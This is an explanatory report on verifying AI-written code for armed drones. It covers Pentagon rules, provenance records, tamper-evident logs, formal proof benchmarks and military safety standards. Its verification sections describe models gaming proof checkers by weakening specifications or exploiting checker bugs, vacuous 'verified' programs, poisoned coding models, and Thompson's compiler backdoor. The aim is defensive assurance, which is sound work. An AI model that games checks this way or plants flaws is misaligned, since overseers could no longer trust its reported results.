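The most detailed official rules on these matters are in the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (DoW Instruction 8430.01, 2026). The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, approved the instruction on 31 August 2026, and it took effect eight days later.

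The procedures define "covered software" to include firmware, operating systems, applications and cloud services that the department or anyone acting on its behalf develops, acquires, integrates or operates. They extend to embedded systems, such as the software inside a drone, and set no minimum price. They neither exempt weapons nor treat them differently, and their list of references omits Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. So the same rules on AI-written code apply to a payroll program and to the boundary module of an armed drone, except where a rule depends on risk or on how critical the function is.

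The instruction's main exclusion is for software that the department funds as basic research, applied research, advanced technology development or prototypes, until that software moves into acquisition or operational use. This is a serious gap for drones, whose software often starts in a prototype. A team may use a coding model to write the boundary module for a demonstration and keep no prompts. When the module later enters service, the rules apply to it and engineers can test, review and rebuild it, but they can't recover the missing prompts. A programme office could close the gap by requesting generation records in prototype contracts as well.

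Parts of the department can also request an exception through an internal website. The instruction sets no criteria for granting one.

The central rule is that AI-written code is unverified input and needs much the same checks as handwritten code. This rule also covers tests and scripts that a model wrote. Before AI-written code enters a codebase, it needs an explicit review for security flaws, safety implications, logical errors and subtle bugs, among other things. The review should catch subtle bugs like the stale clock, though a reviewer could still miss them.

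The instruction requires a human to review and approve AI-generated changes to "security- or safety-critical functionality". The boundary module surely qualifies, but it is less clear whether mission-layer code that ranks possible targets does, because the instruction's glossary defines neither "safety-critical" nor "AI-generated". Other code must also be reviewed, but the instruction does not specify that a person must do it. It also does not bar the developer who prompted the model from being the human reviewer. A contract could settle these questions by listing the functions that need human approval and requiring a second person to give it.

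Developers and their teams "remain fully accountable" for the code, and using AI does not absolve the developer or the government. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, takes this to suggest that personnel could be "on the hook" if things go badly. But the instruction attaches no penalty, and in the Department of War's own playbook, the chain of accountability for teams that mix officials and contractors runs through contracting officers, programme managers and government technical leads, not the individual contractor developer. The department also advises programmes to state which approvals only a government employee may give. Running accountability through officials seems better, because the official who accepts a module has the power to refuse it, which a junior programmer under a deadline often lacks.

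The duty to keep records is limited. Software projects must record the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test software, and include this record in the evidence package. The instruction does not require them to record prompts, context or which parts a model wrote. A contractor could arguably comply with a single line naming the model used on the project. If that model later turned out to be poisoned, the ministry would have to recheck the whole project. The playbook refers to an earlier draft instruction with an "AI bill of materials", which would have covered the behavioural definitions given to AI tools as well as models and training data. The final text omits both the term and the behavioural definitions.

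The instruction is stricter about AI services, allowing non-public departmental information, including code, to be entered into a generative AI service only if the service runs on the department's information systems and has the department's approval. Approved services used for the department's proprietary software must also let designated authorities audit and monitor their use. Auditors can therefore see what developers did with the model, but this requirement gives them no right to inspect its training or weights.

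These duties apply to the parts of the department and reach contractors mainly through contracts. The instruction directs officials to secure contractual access to data from contractors and subcontractors, but that passage covers measures of value and team performance, not the origin of code. A company that writes drone software at its own expense and then sells it may never handle non-public government information while writing it, so the strict rule on AI services might not apply. The buyer would have to ask explicitly for prompts, context and generation records, if possible before the company starts work.

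### Whether a ministry could simply ban AI-written code

Some defence organisations have tried to ban AI-written code, which looks simpler than keeping records of its origin. Sandelin, who leads AI work for a command-and-control centre at NATO's communications agency but writes in a personal capacity, argues that such bans are unenforceable and make matters worse.

The argument starts from the claim that AI-written code is already present throughout the supply chain. A defence application runs on an operating system and hundreds of libraries, and many of the people who maintain them use coding models. Some of Sandelin's figures come from vendors. For example, Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI had generated 20 to 30 per cent of the code in some of the company's repositories, which Sandelin concedes nobody can verify. But the claim does not depend on the exact share. *AI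 Coding Assistants*, part of the official guidance for contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, sets out how to label work done with AI. A ministry that banned all AI-written code could hardly use Linux. It could still ban the use of coding models for the boundary module, which is a much narrower restriction.

Sandelin next assumes that nobody can tell from finished code whether a person or a model wrote it, which is right for a single function. Large samples do differ on average. Improta and colleagues found that AI-written C functions were shorter, but many people write short functions too. The makers of Git AI, a tool for tracking AI contributions, call detecting AI code an "anti-pattern" and instead have coding tools report the lines they wrote.

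A ban may still be enforceable even if nobody can tell from the finished code whether AI wrote it. Nobody can tell from a finished shirt whether a child sewed it, yet governments can enforce child labour laws, if imperfectly, by inspecting factories. The argument that a ban is unenforceable therefore also needs the premise that nobody is watching how the code gets written. Sandelin adds that premise, claiming that no party in the supply chain records which model wrote which line or has any incentive to.

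The first half of that premise is too strong. Two months before Sandelin's essay, *Agent Trace* (2026) by Cursor, the maker of a popular AI code editor, proposed an open format for recording AI contributions, including the model and the related conversation. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Google's coding agent Jules, Cloudflare and several others as backers. A tool called agentdiff writes a signed record of the agent, the model, an excerpt of the prompt and the exact lines. In April 2026, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) reported only early interest in the format. The technical means exist, but a signature shows only that nobody changed a record, not that the record is complete. These tools may not record code that a developer copies by hand from a chat window.

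The second half, about incentives, has better support. The kernel's rule originally asked contributors to name the AI tool and the model version. In July 2026 Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated developer Christian Brauner's proposal to replace both with the word "LLM", on the grounds that naming products gave companies free advertising and added little useful information. Corbet also mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the labels altogether. A copy of the kernel guidance from early September has the new wording. If a model version turns out to be poisoned, the new labels will not show which kernel contributions it helped to write. The change is reasonable for volunteers who review every contribution anyway, but a defence ministry would have wanted the version number and has no contract with the volunteers through which to require it.

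Finally, Sandelin argues that developers under a ban will use the tools in secret, because the tools make them faster and employers reward speed. The ban would then prevent the logging and review that open use allows. This is plausible in an ordinary office with an internet connection, but much less so on a closed development network, where developers have no outside access and the ministry or contractor controls every tool. A developer there could still retype a ten-line function from a phone, but could hardly copy ten thousand lines that way.

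Contracts help in a similar way and have similar limits. A contractor can certify that its generation records are complete, and face liability if they are not. But a false certificate looks the same as a true one, so the ministry needs a way to check. If it can audit the AI service, it can search the service's logged outputs for delivered code that the contractor labelled as human work. This would miss code from a model that a developer used at home. Neither contracts nor closed networks cover the libraries and firmware that others have already written.

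Sandelin is therefore right about general bans but overstates the case against narrow ones. However, a ministry that can enforce a narrow ban can also log every use of a coding model, and it needs the ban less once it has the logs. It may still want to exclude particular models. Sandelin's other conclusion, that records must be made when the code is generated, holds despite all these objections. He makes a modest claim for these records, which is that even an imperfect trail is worth having because it narrows the search after someone discovers that a model is compromised.

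### Logs aboard the drone

The records discussed so far describe how the software was made. After an accident, investigators also need to know what it did. The Department of War's instruction mentions event logging for cloud services and development pipelines, and requires that software logs not leak sensitive information, but it does not list what a drone should record in flight.

For the boundary module, the log should identify the exact binary by its hash, the approved area and the person who loaded it. During the flight it should record each position reading with its error bound, the drone's speed and heading, the distances the module calculated, each command it issued and each time it overrode the mission software. It should also record every abort order, including any that failed the signature check, and every period without a radio link.

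The log should keep raw inputs as well as the module's calculated values. A module with the stale clock would calculate and log that its position was 0.3 seconds old. Investigators could find the error only if the log also recorded when the receiver last found a real position. They could also detect spoofing by comparing the satellite position with the inertial sensor readings, if the log contains both. Ten entries a second at 200 bytes each take up about 7 megabytes an hour, so storage is not an obstacle.

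People may have reasons to alter a log after a drone has crossed a town or hit the wrong building. A hash chain makes alterations visible. Let *r*ₙ be the *n*th entry and *H* a hash function. The drone stores with each entry the value

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ),

so that every value depends on all the entries before it. If someone changes entry 5,000 to hide a late abort order, every value from *h*₅₀₀₀ onwards stops matching. A careful forger would recalculate them all. To prevent this, the drone can send its latest value to the ground at intervals, or sign it with a key in a protected chip. The forger's version will then disagree with a value that is out of reach. The ground station should also keep the number of the last entry it knows of, because cutting off the end of a log leaves the rest of the chain intact.

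An enemy who captures a drone might extract the key that seals its log entries. The drone can limit the damage by sealing each entry with a new secret key. It calculates each key from the previous one with a one-way function, then erases the previous one. Whoever takes the current key can forge later entries but not earlier ones. The ministry keeps a copy of the first key, so it can recalculate the whole series and check every seal. Encrypting the log is a separate precaution, because an enemy who can read it could find the launch site.

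A hash chain shows that nobody changed a log entry after the drone wrote it, but not that the entry was true. The log-forging weakness that Santos de Moura and colleagues found in almost every model's code would let false entries into the log, and the chain would protect them from later changes just as it protects true ones. So the software that writes the log needs as much review as the module it records.

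Many armed drones destroy themselves and their logs when they strike, and jamming may prevent them from transmitting anything first. For these drones, the ministry has to rely on records it can keep on the ground: the hash of the installed binary, the approved area, the operator's orders and when they were sent, and whatever the drone reported before the link failed.

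## Verification of code against a specification

Engineers would rather find a fault before the drone takes off than have investigators use a flight log to help explain an accident. Verifying the code against a specification can find such faults, but the check will be imprecise if the specification is vague.

### A precise specification for the boundary module

The rule that the module should return when its position is more than two seconds old does not specify when the two seconds begin. A programmer could count from when the receiver measured the position, when the module received it, or when the receiver last sent a message of any kind.

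To settle this, let *t* be the current time and *τ* the time at which the receiver measured the latest position it has sent. As before, *e* is the error bound of that position and *d* is its distance from the nearest edge. Let *v* be the drone's speed in metres per second, and suppose the drone needs 30 metres to turn. Every 0.1 seconds, the module must issue the command in the first of these rules that applies:

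1. If a genuine abort order has arrived since take-off, "return".
2. If *t* − *τ* > 2 seconds or *e* > 50 metres, "return".
3. If *d* ≤ *e* + 2*v* + 30, "turn inward".
4. In all other cases, "continue".

The term 2*v* is the distance the drone covers in two seconds, the maximum age that the second rule accepts. At 15 metres per second and with an error bound of 20 metres, the drone again has to turn 80 metres from the edge. A full specification would add similar rules for the height limits and define a genuine abort order by its digital signature. The fourth rule prevents a module that sends every drone home straight after take-off from meeting the specification.

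A coding model could plausibly write the stale-clock fault like this:

```
when a message arrives from the receiver:
    clock = now
    if the message contains a position:
        store the position and its error bound

at each check:
    age = now - clock
```

The line "clock = now" is wrong. It should come after the "if" and set the clock to the time of measurement. In the current code, a stream of messages without positions keeps the second rule from applying.

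### What each method would find

Testing runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the specification. Coverage measures how much of the program the tests exercised. Statement coverage counts the lines they ran, and branch coverage also requires them to run both the true and false outcomes of every "if". Aviation engineers use a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage, for their most critical software. It requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own. For the second rule, one test would need an old position with a small error bound, and another would need a fresh position with a large error bound.

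Suppose a team tests the faulty module by switching the receiver off. The messages stop, the age grows, and after two seconds the module correctly issues "return". Another test sends a single message without a position and confirms that the module keeps the stored one. Together with an ordinary flight, these tests run every line shown above and take the "if" both ways, and they all pass. Only a test that sends messages without positions for more than two seconds would catch the fault. Measuring coverage would not reveal that this test is missing, because it only identifies code that no test has run.

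Static analysis examines code without running it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends it for finding deadlocks, race conditions (errors that depend on which of two processes acts first) and buffer overflows. It uses few enough resources that developers can run it on all the code after every change. But a standard analyser checks for patterns that are wrong in almost any program. Storing the current time in a variable is not one of them, so the analyser would miss the stale clock.

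In model checking, an engineer builds a simplified, finite model of the system and a tool explores every state the model can reach. Suppose the modelled receiver does one of three things every half second: it sends a position, sends a message without one, or stays silent. The tool searches for any sequence that ends in "continue" with a position more than two seconds old. It would soon find a position followed by five messages without positions, and the engineer could replay that sequence. But if the engineer had modelled a receiver that either sends positions or falls silent, the tool would find no such sequence.

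Deductive proof can work on the program itself. The engineer writes the specification in a formal language, and a proof tool checks an argument that every possible run of the program satisfies it. For the second rule, the argument needs an invariant, a statement that remains true after every message, which here is that the clock equals *τ*. The proof fails at a message without a position, because the clock changes and *τ* does not. Nobody has to think of that message in advance, since the proof must cover every message the program can receive. But if the specification had measured the age from the receiver's latest message, the proof would have succeeded despite the fault.

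The guidebook warns that formal methods require expensive expertise, can take too much computation for very large systems and may not suit software that interacts with the physical world in complex ways. Most of an aircraft's software will therefore still depend on testing.

### How many test missions a claim needs

Test flights can also support a statistical claim about how often the module fails. Suppose a ministry wants 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability per mission is under 1 in 1,000. If the failure probability is *p*, the chance of *n* missions in a row without failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The ministry needs enough missions that a module with *p* = 0.001 would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

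0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2.

The ministry therefore needs 2,995 missions without a failure, which takes about ten months at ten flights a day. To show a failure probability under 1 in 10,000, it needs almost 30,000 missions. To tolerate one failure at the original level, it has to plan for about 4,740 missions from the start.

The calculation assumes that the missions are independent, that test conditions occur in the same proportions as in real operations, and that testers notice every failure. Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of missions, but flying one simulated route 2,995 times with the same settings amounts to a single test, because fixed code will normally do the same thing each time.

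The assumption about conditions is the hardest to satisfy for a military drone. Suppose that on 5 per cent of wartime missions the receiver loses its signal but keeps sending messages, and the drone then leaves its area because its clock is stale. If this never happens on the test range, the module can complete 2,995 test missions without a failure and still fail on 1 wartime mission in 20. An enemy who learns of the fault can raise that share by jamming more often. The Department of Defense's guidebook acknowledges that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and that many serious failures are very rare. It recommends continuing to test after the system enters service.

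The claim also applies only to the version that flew. If a contractor changes one line, the count strictly goes back to zero, because nobody has flown the new program. Engineers may argue that rewording a status message cannot affect the boundary decision, and they may well be right, but the claim then rests on their analysis as well as on the flights. Coding models make this problem worse because they make changes quick and easy. A contractor that updates the module every week would never finish the count. A proof is easier to keep up to date, because a computer can recheck it after each change and identify the steps that no longer work.

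### A verified helicopter under attack

The best-known trial of formal proof on a military aircraft was High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran before today's coding models existed. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their tools on an open-source quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

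The aircraft's software ran on seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) with a formal proof of correctness. According to *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025), researchers showed that seL4 could stop an exploit in one piece of software from affecting another. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that verifying seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of C took about 20 person-years and more than 100,000 lines of proof.

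At the start of the programme, a red team of professional hackers took over the vehicles remotely. At the end, the team attacked the helicopter in flight with two test pilots on board, and failed (DARPA, 2025). The pilots said they noticed no difference in how it flew. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* dates the flight to February 2017 and adds that the safety pilot did not touch the controls. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019), the attacks came from rogue camera software and from a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. They compromised some subsystems but did not affect the helicopter's safe operation.

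Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes a quadcopter with conventional software that fared much worse. Hackers broke into its camera, overwrote the keys that protected its radio link and flew it back to their own base. Isolation matters for the boundary module because a proof about the module gives little assurance if a flaw in the camera lets an attacker overwrite the module's memory.

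Nobody proved that the whole helicopter was correct, and a failed attack shows only what one team could not do with the time and access it had. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* describes a type of attack that still threatens the HACMS approach. HACMS also focused on security. It would have protected a boundary module from the hacked camera, but if the module's clock had been stale, the aircraft would still have flown out of its area.

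### Models that write code with proofs

Few projects can spend 20 person-years on proof. For several years, researchers have tested whether models can do this work instead, and recent tests often use Dafny, Verus (a tool for Rust programs) or Lean. In Dafny and Verus, the author adds conditions and hints to the program, and an automatic solver fills in most of the argument. In Lean, the author supplies a full proof, often with the help of automatic tactics, and a small kernel checks it.

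*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models by giving them formal specifications and asking for both a program and a proof. For most tasks, the models had five attempts and received the proof tool's error messages between attempts.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44% |
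| Lean | 17.9% | 27% |

Results for C, which runs on many drones, were similar to those for Verus. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), 31.4 per cent of 2,727 C outputs from three models passed verification. The rate rose from 24.6 per cent when the models started from a plain-language description to 39.9 per cent when they started from the most complete specification.

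The tasks become harder when the model has to write the specification too. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,006 programming-competition problems in Rust. The best of ten models, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code from a description 97.5 per cent of the time and a correct specification 57.2 per cent of the time. Given correct code and a correct specification, it produced an acceptable proof for 13.8 per cent of the problems. It completed the whole sequence, from description to proved program, for 6.8 per cent.

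Proof writing has improved very quickly since then. A few months later, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) restated the VeriContest problems as 1,325 theorems in Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The two results are not directly comparable, because Opus 5.5 is a newer model and could submit each proof up to 40 times, with feedback. The researchers were also testing their own company's tool. When they ran the benchmark's original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest proofs, allowing ten attempts, the model solved 49, though published solutions may have helped it. Even so, proving that given code meets a given specification no longer seems to be the main obstacle for programs of this size.

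These problems still differ from drone software. VeriContest excludes floating-point arithmetic, which computers usually use to handle fractions and which the boundary module would normally use to calculate *d*. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) points out that earlier proof benchmarks also left out most concurrency, in which several processes run at once and share memory.

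*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) shows that AI-assisted proof can handle concurrency. The two researchers used AI agents to help prove properties of xv6, a human-written, Unix-like operating-system kernel of 6,657 lines. The proof covers several processor cores, interrupts and sudden power failures. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and took 102 days, including the time to develop the method. That is far less time than seL4 required, although the two projects proved different things. The researchers laid out the overall plan and wrote instructions for the agents that were about three times as long as the paper.

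### How researchers excluded empty proofs

A model can make a proof trivial by weakening the specification, or by inserting a command that makes the checker assume what it should prove. Bursuc and colleagues blocked the known tricks of this kind. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) compared the original conditions with the submitted ones, and used a second model to look for definitions that the first had rewritten to be trivially true. Serbanuta and colleagues rejected any proof that changed the theorem by even a byte or relied on assumptions beyond Lean's three standard ones.

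Such checks keep a model from tampering with the specification, but the original specification may be too weak. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful answers by hand and found that roughly 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations from another language.

Xie and colleagues looked for weak specifications by generating wrong answers and checking whether the specification rejected them. They found 60 incomplete specifications in a collection that people had already reviewed. In one problem, the task is to find the first and last positions of a number in a list, and the specification accepted −9 and −8 as the answer. A ministry could test the boundary module's specification the same way, by listing commands that would be clearly wrong in given situations and checking that the specification forbids each one.

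Without such checks, a verification rate can mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for generating Dafny code. On one benchmark the verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs stated no condition on their output. For those programs, the verifier had checked basic properties, such as whether they would finish, but not whether their answers were right. A contractor could use such a method and truthfully report that 99 per cent of its code had passed formal verification.

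Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every proof to refer to a separate specification, but between 11 and 15 per cent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. This suggests that many of the specifications did not capture the task.

### Whether proof makes the author irrelevant

If models can prove their code correct, a ministry might stop caring who or what wrote it. The argument runs as follows:

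1. The specification contains everything the ministry needs from the module.
2. The proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and the compiled program does what the proved source code does.
3. The processor, the sensors and the aircraft behave as the proof assumes.
4. The checker has accepted a proof that this module meets the specification.
5. So the module will do what the ministry needs, whoever wrote it.

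None of the premises concerns who wrote the module, so if they all hold, the conclusion holds whether the module came from a trusted engineer or a poisoned model. Anyone can confirm the fourth premise by running the checker, but the first three are harder to establish.

#### Whether the specification is right

The specification at the start of this section has a small gap. Suppose the latest reading is exactly two seconds old, and *d* is half a metre more than the limit in the third rule. The module issues "continue". At the next check the reading is 2.1 seconds old, and the module issues "return". By then the drone, flying at 15 metres per second, has travelled 31.5 metres since the reading, and it needs another 30 to turn. That makes 61.5 metres, but the specification allowed for 60. If the reading overstated the drone's distance from the edge by the full error bound, the drone will cross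 the boundary by a metre.

A module that behaves this way meets the specification. An engineer could find the gap in the rules by trying to prove, from those rules and a simple model of the drone's motion, that the drone never leaves its area. The proof would fail until someone allowed for the extra 0.1 seconds. Someone still has to state the aim of the rules correctly, but one sentence about staying inside an area is easier to get right than four interacting rules.

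Specifications also leave out things that seem too obvious to mention. Breen and colleagues ran 127 verified programs on the original tests for the same problems. Only 38 passed, and the other 89 ran out of time or memory, which the specifications had not limited. A boundary module would be just as useless if it obeyed every abort order ten seconds late. The theorem about xv6 restricts what the system may output but does not require it to output anything. It also does not rule out leaks of data from one program to another, which could give away a drone's position.

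The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) reports that requirements in ordinary language are often imprecise, and that formal specifications are not widely used, partly because many practitioners find them difficult to write. Contractors will therefore be tempted to have a coding model write the specification as well. If the model misreads the ministry's request and writes the specification, the code and the proof from the same misreading, all three will be consistent. People who know what the ministry wants therefore need to write the specification, or at least read every line of it. This is practical for the boundary module but a serious job for an entire kernel, since even the simplest abstract specification of seL4 runs to about 3,000 lines.

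#### Whether the checker and compiler are sound

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in 1984 how a compiler could betray perfectly clean source code. Thompson, in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described an attack on the Unix login program:

1. Thompson changed the C compiler so that, whenever it compiled the login program, it made the program accept a second password that he knew.
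2. Anyone reading the compiler's source code could have seen this change. So he added another, which recognised when the compiler was compiling a compiler and inserted both changes into the result.
3. He compiled this version once and then deleted both changes from the source code.
4. When anyone used the altered compiler to compile the clean source code, it produced another altered compiler.

After this, neither the login program's source code nor the compiler's contained anything suspicious, so even a correct proof about either would not have helped. A compiler altered in the same way could make the boundary module ignore abort orders. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) reproduces Thompson's warning that the same trick would work in an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode, where it would be harder to detect. Thompson suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software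 might be more important than trusting any statement that it is clean, which is nearly the opposite of the argument for relying on proof.

Engineers now have better defences against a tampered compiler. One is to compile the compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to compile the same source code again, and compare the output with what the suspect compiler produces from that source. If the build is reproducible, the two outputs should match exactly. A difference exposes the tampering, but the check will miss it if both compilers carry the same hidden change. Another defence is to use a compiler with its own proof of correctness, such as CompCert for C. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved their theorem about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so they did not need to trust the compiler, though they still had to trust the proof checker.

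A proof checker also has to be more robust when a model writes the proofs than when an engineer does. An engineer who finds a bug in the checker by accident will probably report it. A model that keeps trying until the checker accepts something may exploit the bug without anyone noticing, and a poisoned model could do so by design. Bursuc and colleagues anticipated that a model might open a comment in one part of a file and close it in another, so that the checker ignored the specification in between, but none of the models tried this. A ministry that accepts proofs from an opaque author should run the checker on its own machines, and preferably run a second, independently written checker too. Lean suits this better than Verus because it produces a proof that others can recheck, whereas Verus users have to rely on a solver's result.

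#### Whether the hardware and sensors behave as modelled

A proof about a program relies on a description of the processor that will run it, and that description can be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official formal model of the RISC-V processor design when they used it. Their proof also applies only to processors that order memory operations in certain ways.

The boundary module depends even more on its sensors. Its proof would assume that the drone's true position lies within *e* of the estimate, and an enemy who spoofs satellite navigation can make that assumption false. The proof would also assume that the drone can turn within 30 metres, but with a strong wind behind it, the drone might need 40. Engineers have to measure such distances in flight, and a monitor that acts during flight can help when an assumption fails.

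A proof therefore establishes only that the code meets this specification under these assumptions, but it does so no matter who wrote the code. This is especially useful against planted flaws, because a valid proof covers every input, including a rare trigger that random tests would miss. If a flaw breaks the specification, the proof will fail however cleverly the attacker hid it. A ministry could then move some of its scarce reviewers from the code to the specification and the assumptions. It would still want to know where the code came from, because the proof doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out.

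### Why proof does not reach target recognition

A network that recognises tanks fails the first premise, because nobody can define a tank in terms of pixels. Researchers can still prove a more limited property called robustness. The network is robust at a picture *x* if it gives the same label to every picture in which each pixel differs from the corresponding pixel of *x* by at most a small number *ε*. This property matters because, as the National Academies note, an adversary can change a picture in ways that people cannot see and completely alter the network's answer. But such proofs are difficult to scale to large networks, and each one covers only the pictures close to *x*. A picture of a tank from a new angle, or under a camouflage net, differs from *x* by far more than *ε*.

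Robustness also means only that the label is stable, so a network that labels every picture "tank" is perfectly robust. To show that the labels are correct, engineers have to test the network on pictures whose contents they know. The count of 2,995 applies here with all its assumptions, including that the test pictures resemble the battlefield, which an enemy can deliberately undermine by building decoys.

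Proof can still cover the ordinary code around the network. Engineers could prove, for example, that the drone never releases a weapon outside the approved area or after receiving an abort order, whatever label the network produces. Such a proof would limit the harm from a wrong label, but inside the approved area the drone could still mistake a tractor for a tank.

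## How much checking each component needs

Testing, review and proof all need skilled people, and no ministry has enough of them to check every part of a drone equally thoroughly. Engineers in defence and aviation therefore decide how rigorously to check software by how much harm a failure could do and how much control the software has over the outcome. Software that releases a weapon needs more checking than software that shows a drone's position on a map, because an operator may notice a wrong position before it causes harm, but there may be no time for anyone to stop a mistaken release.

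### Severity and control in MIL-STD-882E

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) turns this principle into a procedure that US defence contracts can require. It starts from the mishap, an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, or damage to property or the environment, and ranks mishaps by the worst they could do:

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
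| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury that costs no working days | Under $100,000 |

Injury or financial loss alone is enough to put a mishap in a category, as is environmental damage on a similar scale. The price of the drone therefore matters less than what it could hit. Losing a $500 drone in an empty field is negligible, but a crash that could kill someone is catastrophic, even if the drone is just as cheap.

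For most hazards, the standard combines severity with probability. It does not rely on probability for software, because engineers can rarely estimate from past data how often a particular function will fail. It uses the software's degree of control instead, in five categories:

1. *Autonomous*: the software controls hazardous hardware, and nothing else can detect a failure and safely step in.
2. *Semi-autonomous*: the software controls hazardous hardware, but an independent safety mechanism has time to step in. This category also covers displays that an operator must act on immediately to prevent a mishap.
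3. *Redundant fault tolerant*: someone or something else must complete each command, and several independent safeguards cover each hazard.
4. *Influential*: the software informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator's response.
5. *No safety impact*.

"Autonomous" means something different here than in Directive 3000.09. A flight controller that never selects a target is autonomous in this sense if nothing can catch its mistakes.

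Severity and control together give a criticality index from 1, the strictest, to 5:

| Control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour, which is the minimum analysis and testing the programme must do. At index 1, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety-specific testing. Index 2 drops the analysis of the code, and index 3 also drops the analysis of the design. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no analysis or testing.

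Under MIL-STD-882E alone, AI-written code at index 2 could enter service without anyone analysing it. The department's 2026 instruction on software would require a review, but it guarantees a human reviewer only for "safety-critical" code and doesn't define that term. MIL-STD-882E defines it as anything whose failure could have catastrophic or critical results. A contract that used this definition would guarantee a human reviewer for every function at index 1 or 2.

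A programme can still skip the work. If the tasks for index 1 are incomplete, the programme manager must record the software's contribution to risk as high, then either pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. A user representative must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

### Four components of an armed drone

If an armed drone operates near a town, a failure could kill civilians or friendly soldiers. Severity is then catastrophic for any component that can contribute to such a failure, so the index depends on how much control the component has.

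A map display that helps the operator follow the mission is influential, which gives it index 3. But if the operator has to watch the map and send an abort order when the drone nears the boundary, the same program is semi-autonomous and rises to index 1. If the map then freezes, as Burke's did on an early flight, the operator sees a drone safely inside its area and does nothing. A ministry therefore cannot classify a display without knowing what the operator is supposed to do with it.

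The route planner is semi-autonomous for the hazard of leaving the approved area, because the boundary-and-abort module can override it. A semi-autonomous component in the catastrophic column still gets index 1, so adding this one safeguard does not reduce the checking the planner needs. The planner could drop to index 2 if something else had to complete each of its commands and several independent safeguards covered the hazard. However, the boundary module does not stop the planner from flying the drone into a friendly helicopter inside the area. Engineers therefore have to classify the planner separately for each hazard and check it to the strictest index that results.

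The boundary-and-abort module is autonomous if no other mechanism can bring the drone back. The abort order cannot protect against a fault in the module, because the order passes through the module. The module therefore has index 1, even though its purpose is to make the drone safer. The standard also counts an item as safety-critical if engineers rely on it to reduce a catastrophic or critical hazard.

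Software that can release a weapon without further human action is classed as autonomous and also has index 1. The scale has no stricter grade, so the matrix does not separate this software from the boundary module. The required tasks are also harder to carry out if a trained network chooses the target, because target recognition has no complete specification. For AI-based autonomy, *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (Fasano and Silva, 2026) recommends more emphasis on requirements for what a system must never do. It finds that the US department has no structured method for developing and testing such requirements.

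MIL-STD-882E has other weaknesses. *In-depth* testing could mean almost anything unless a contract defines it, and *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises the standard for giving little detail about specific measures for each level of risk. A Pentagon working group found 62 gaps in the standard (DeLuca and Vega, *MIL-STD-882E*, 2024). A September 2023 amendment to the standard carried out part of the Pentagon's plan to reduce civilian harm, and a year later the group was still considering a full revision.

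### The levels of DO-178C

Civil aviation has a more detailed standard for software, DO-178C, published in December 2011. It assigns each piece of software a level according to the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft and the people aboard. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet, such as showing that every requirement has a test. It also determines how many of these objectives need independence, which usually means that someone other than the developer checks the work.

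| Level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Moving from Level B to Level A adds only two objectives but 12 more independent checks. Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage.

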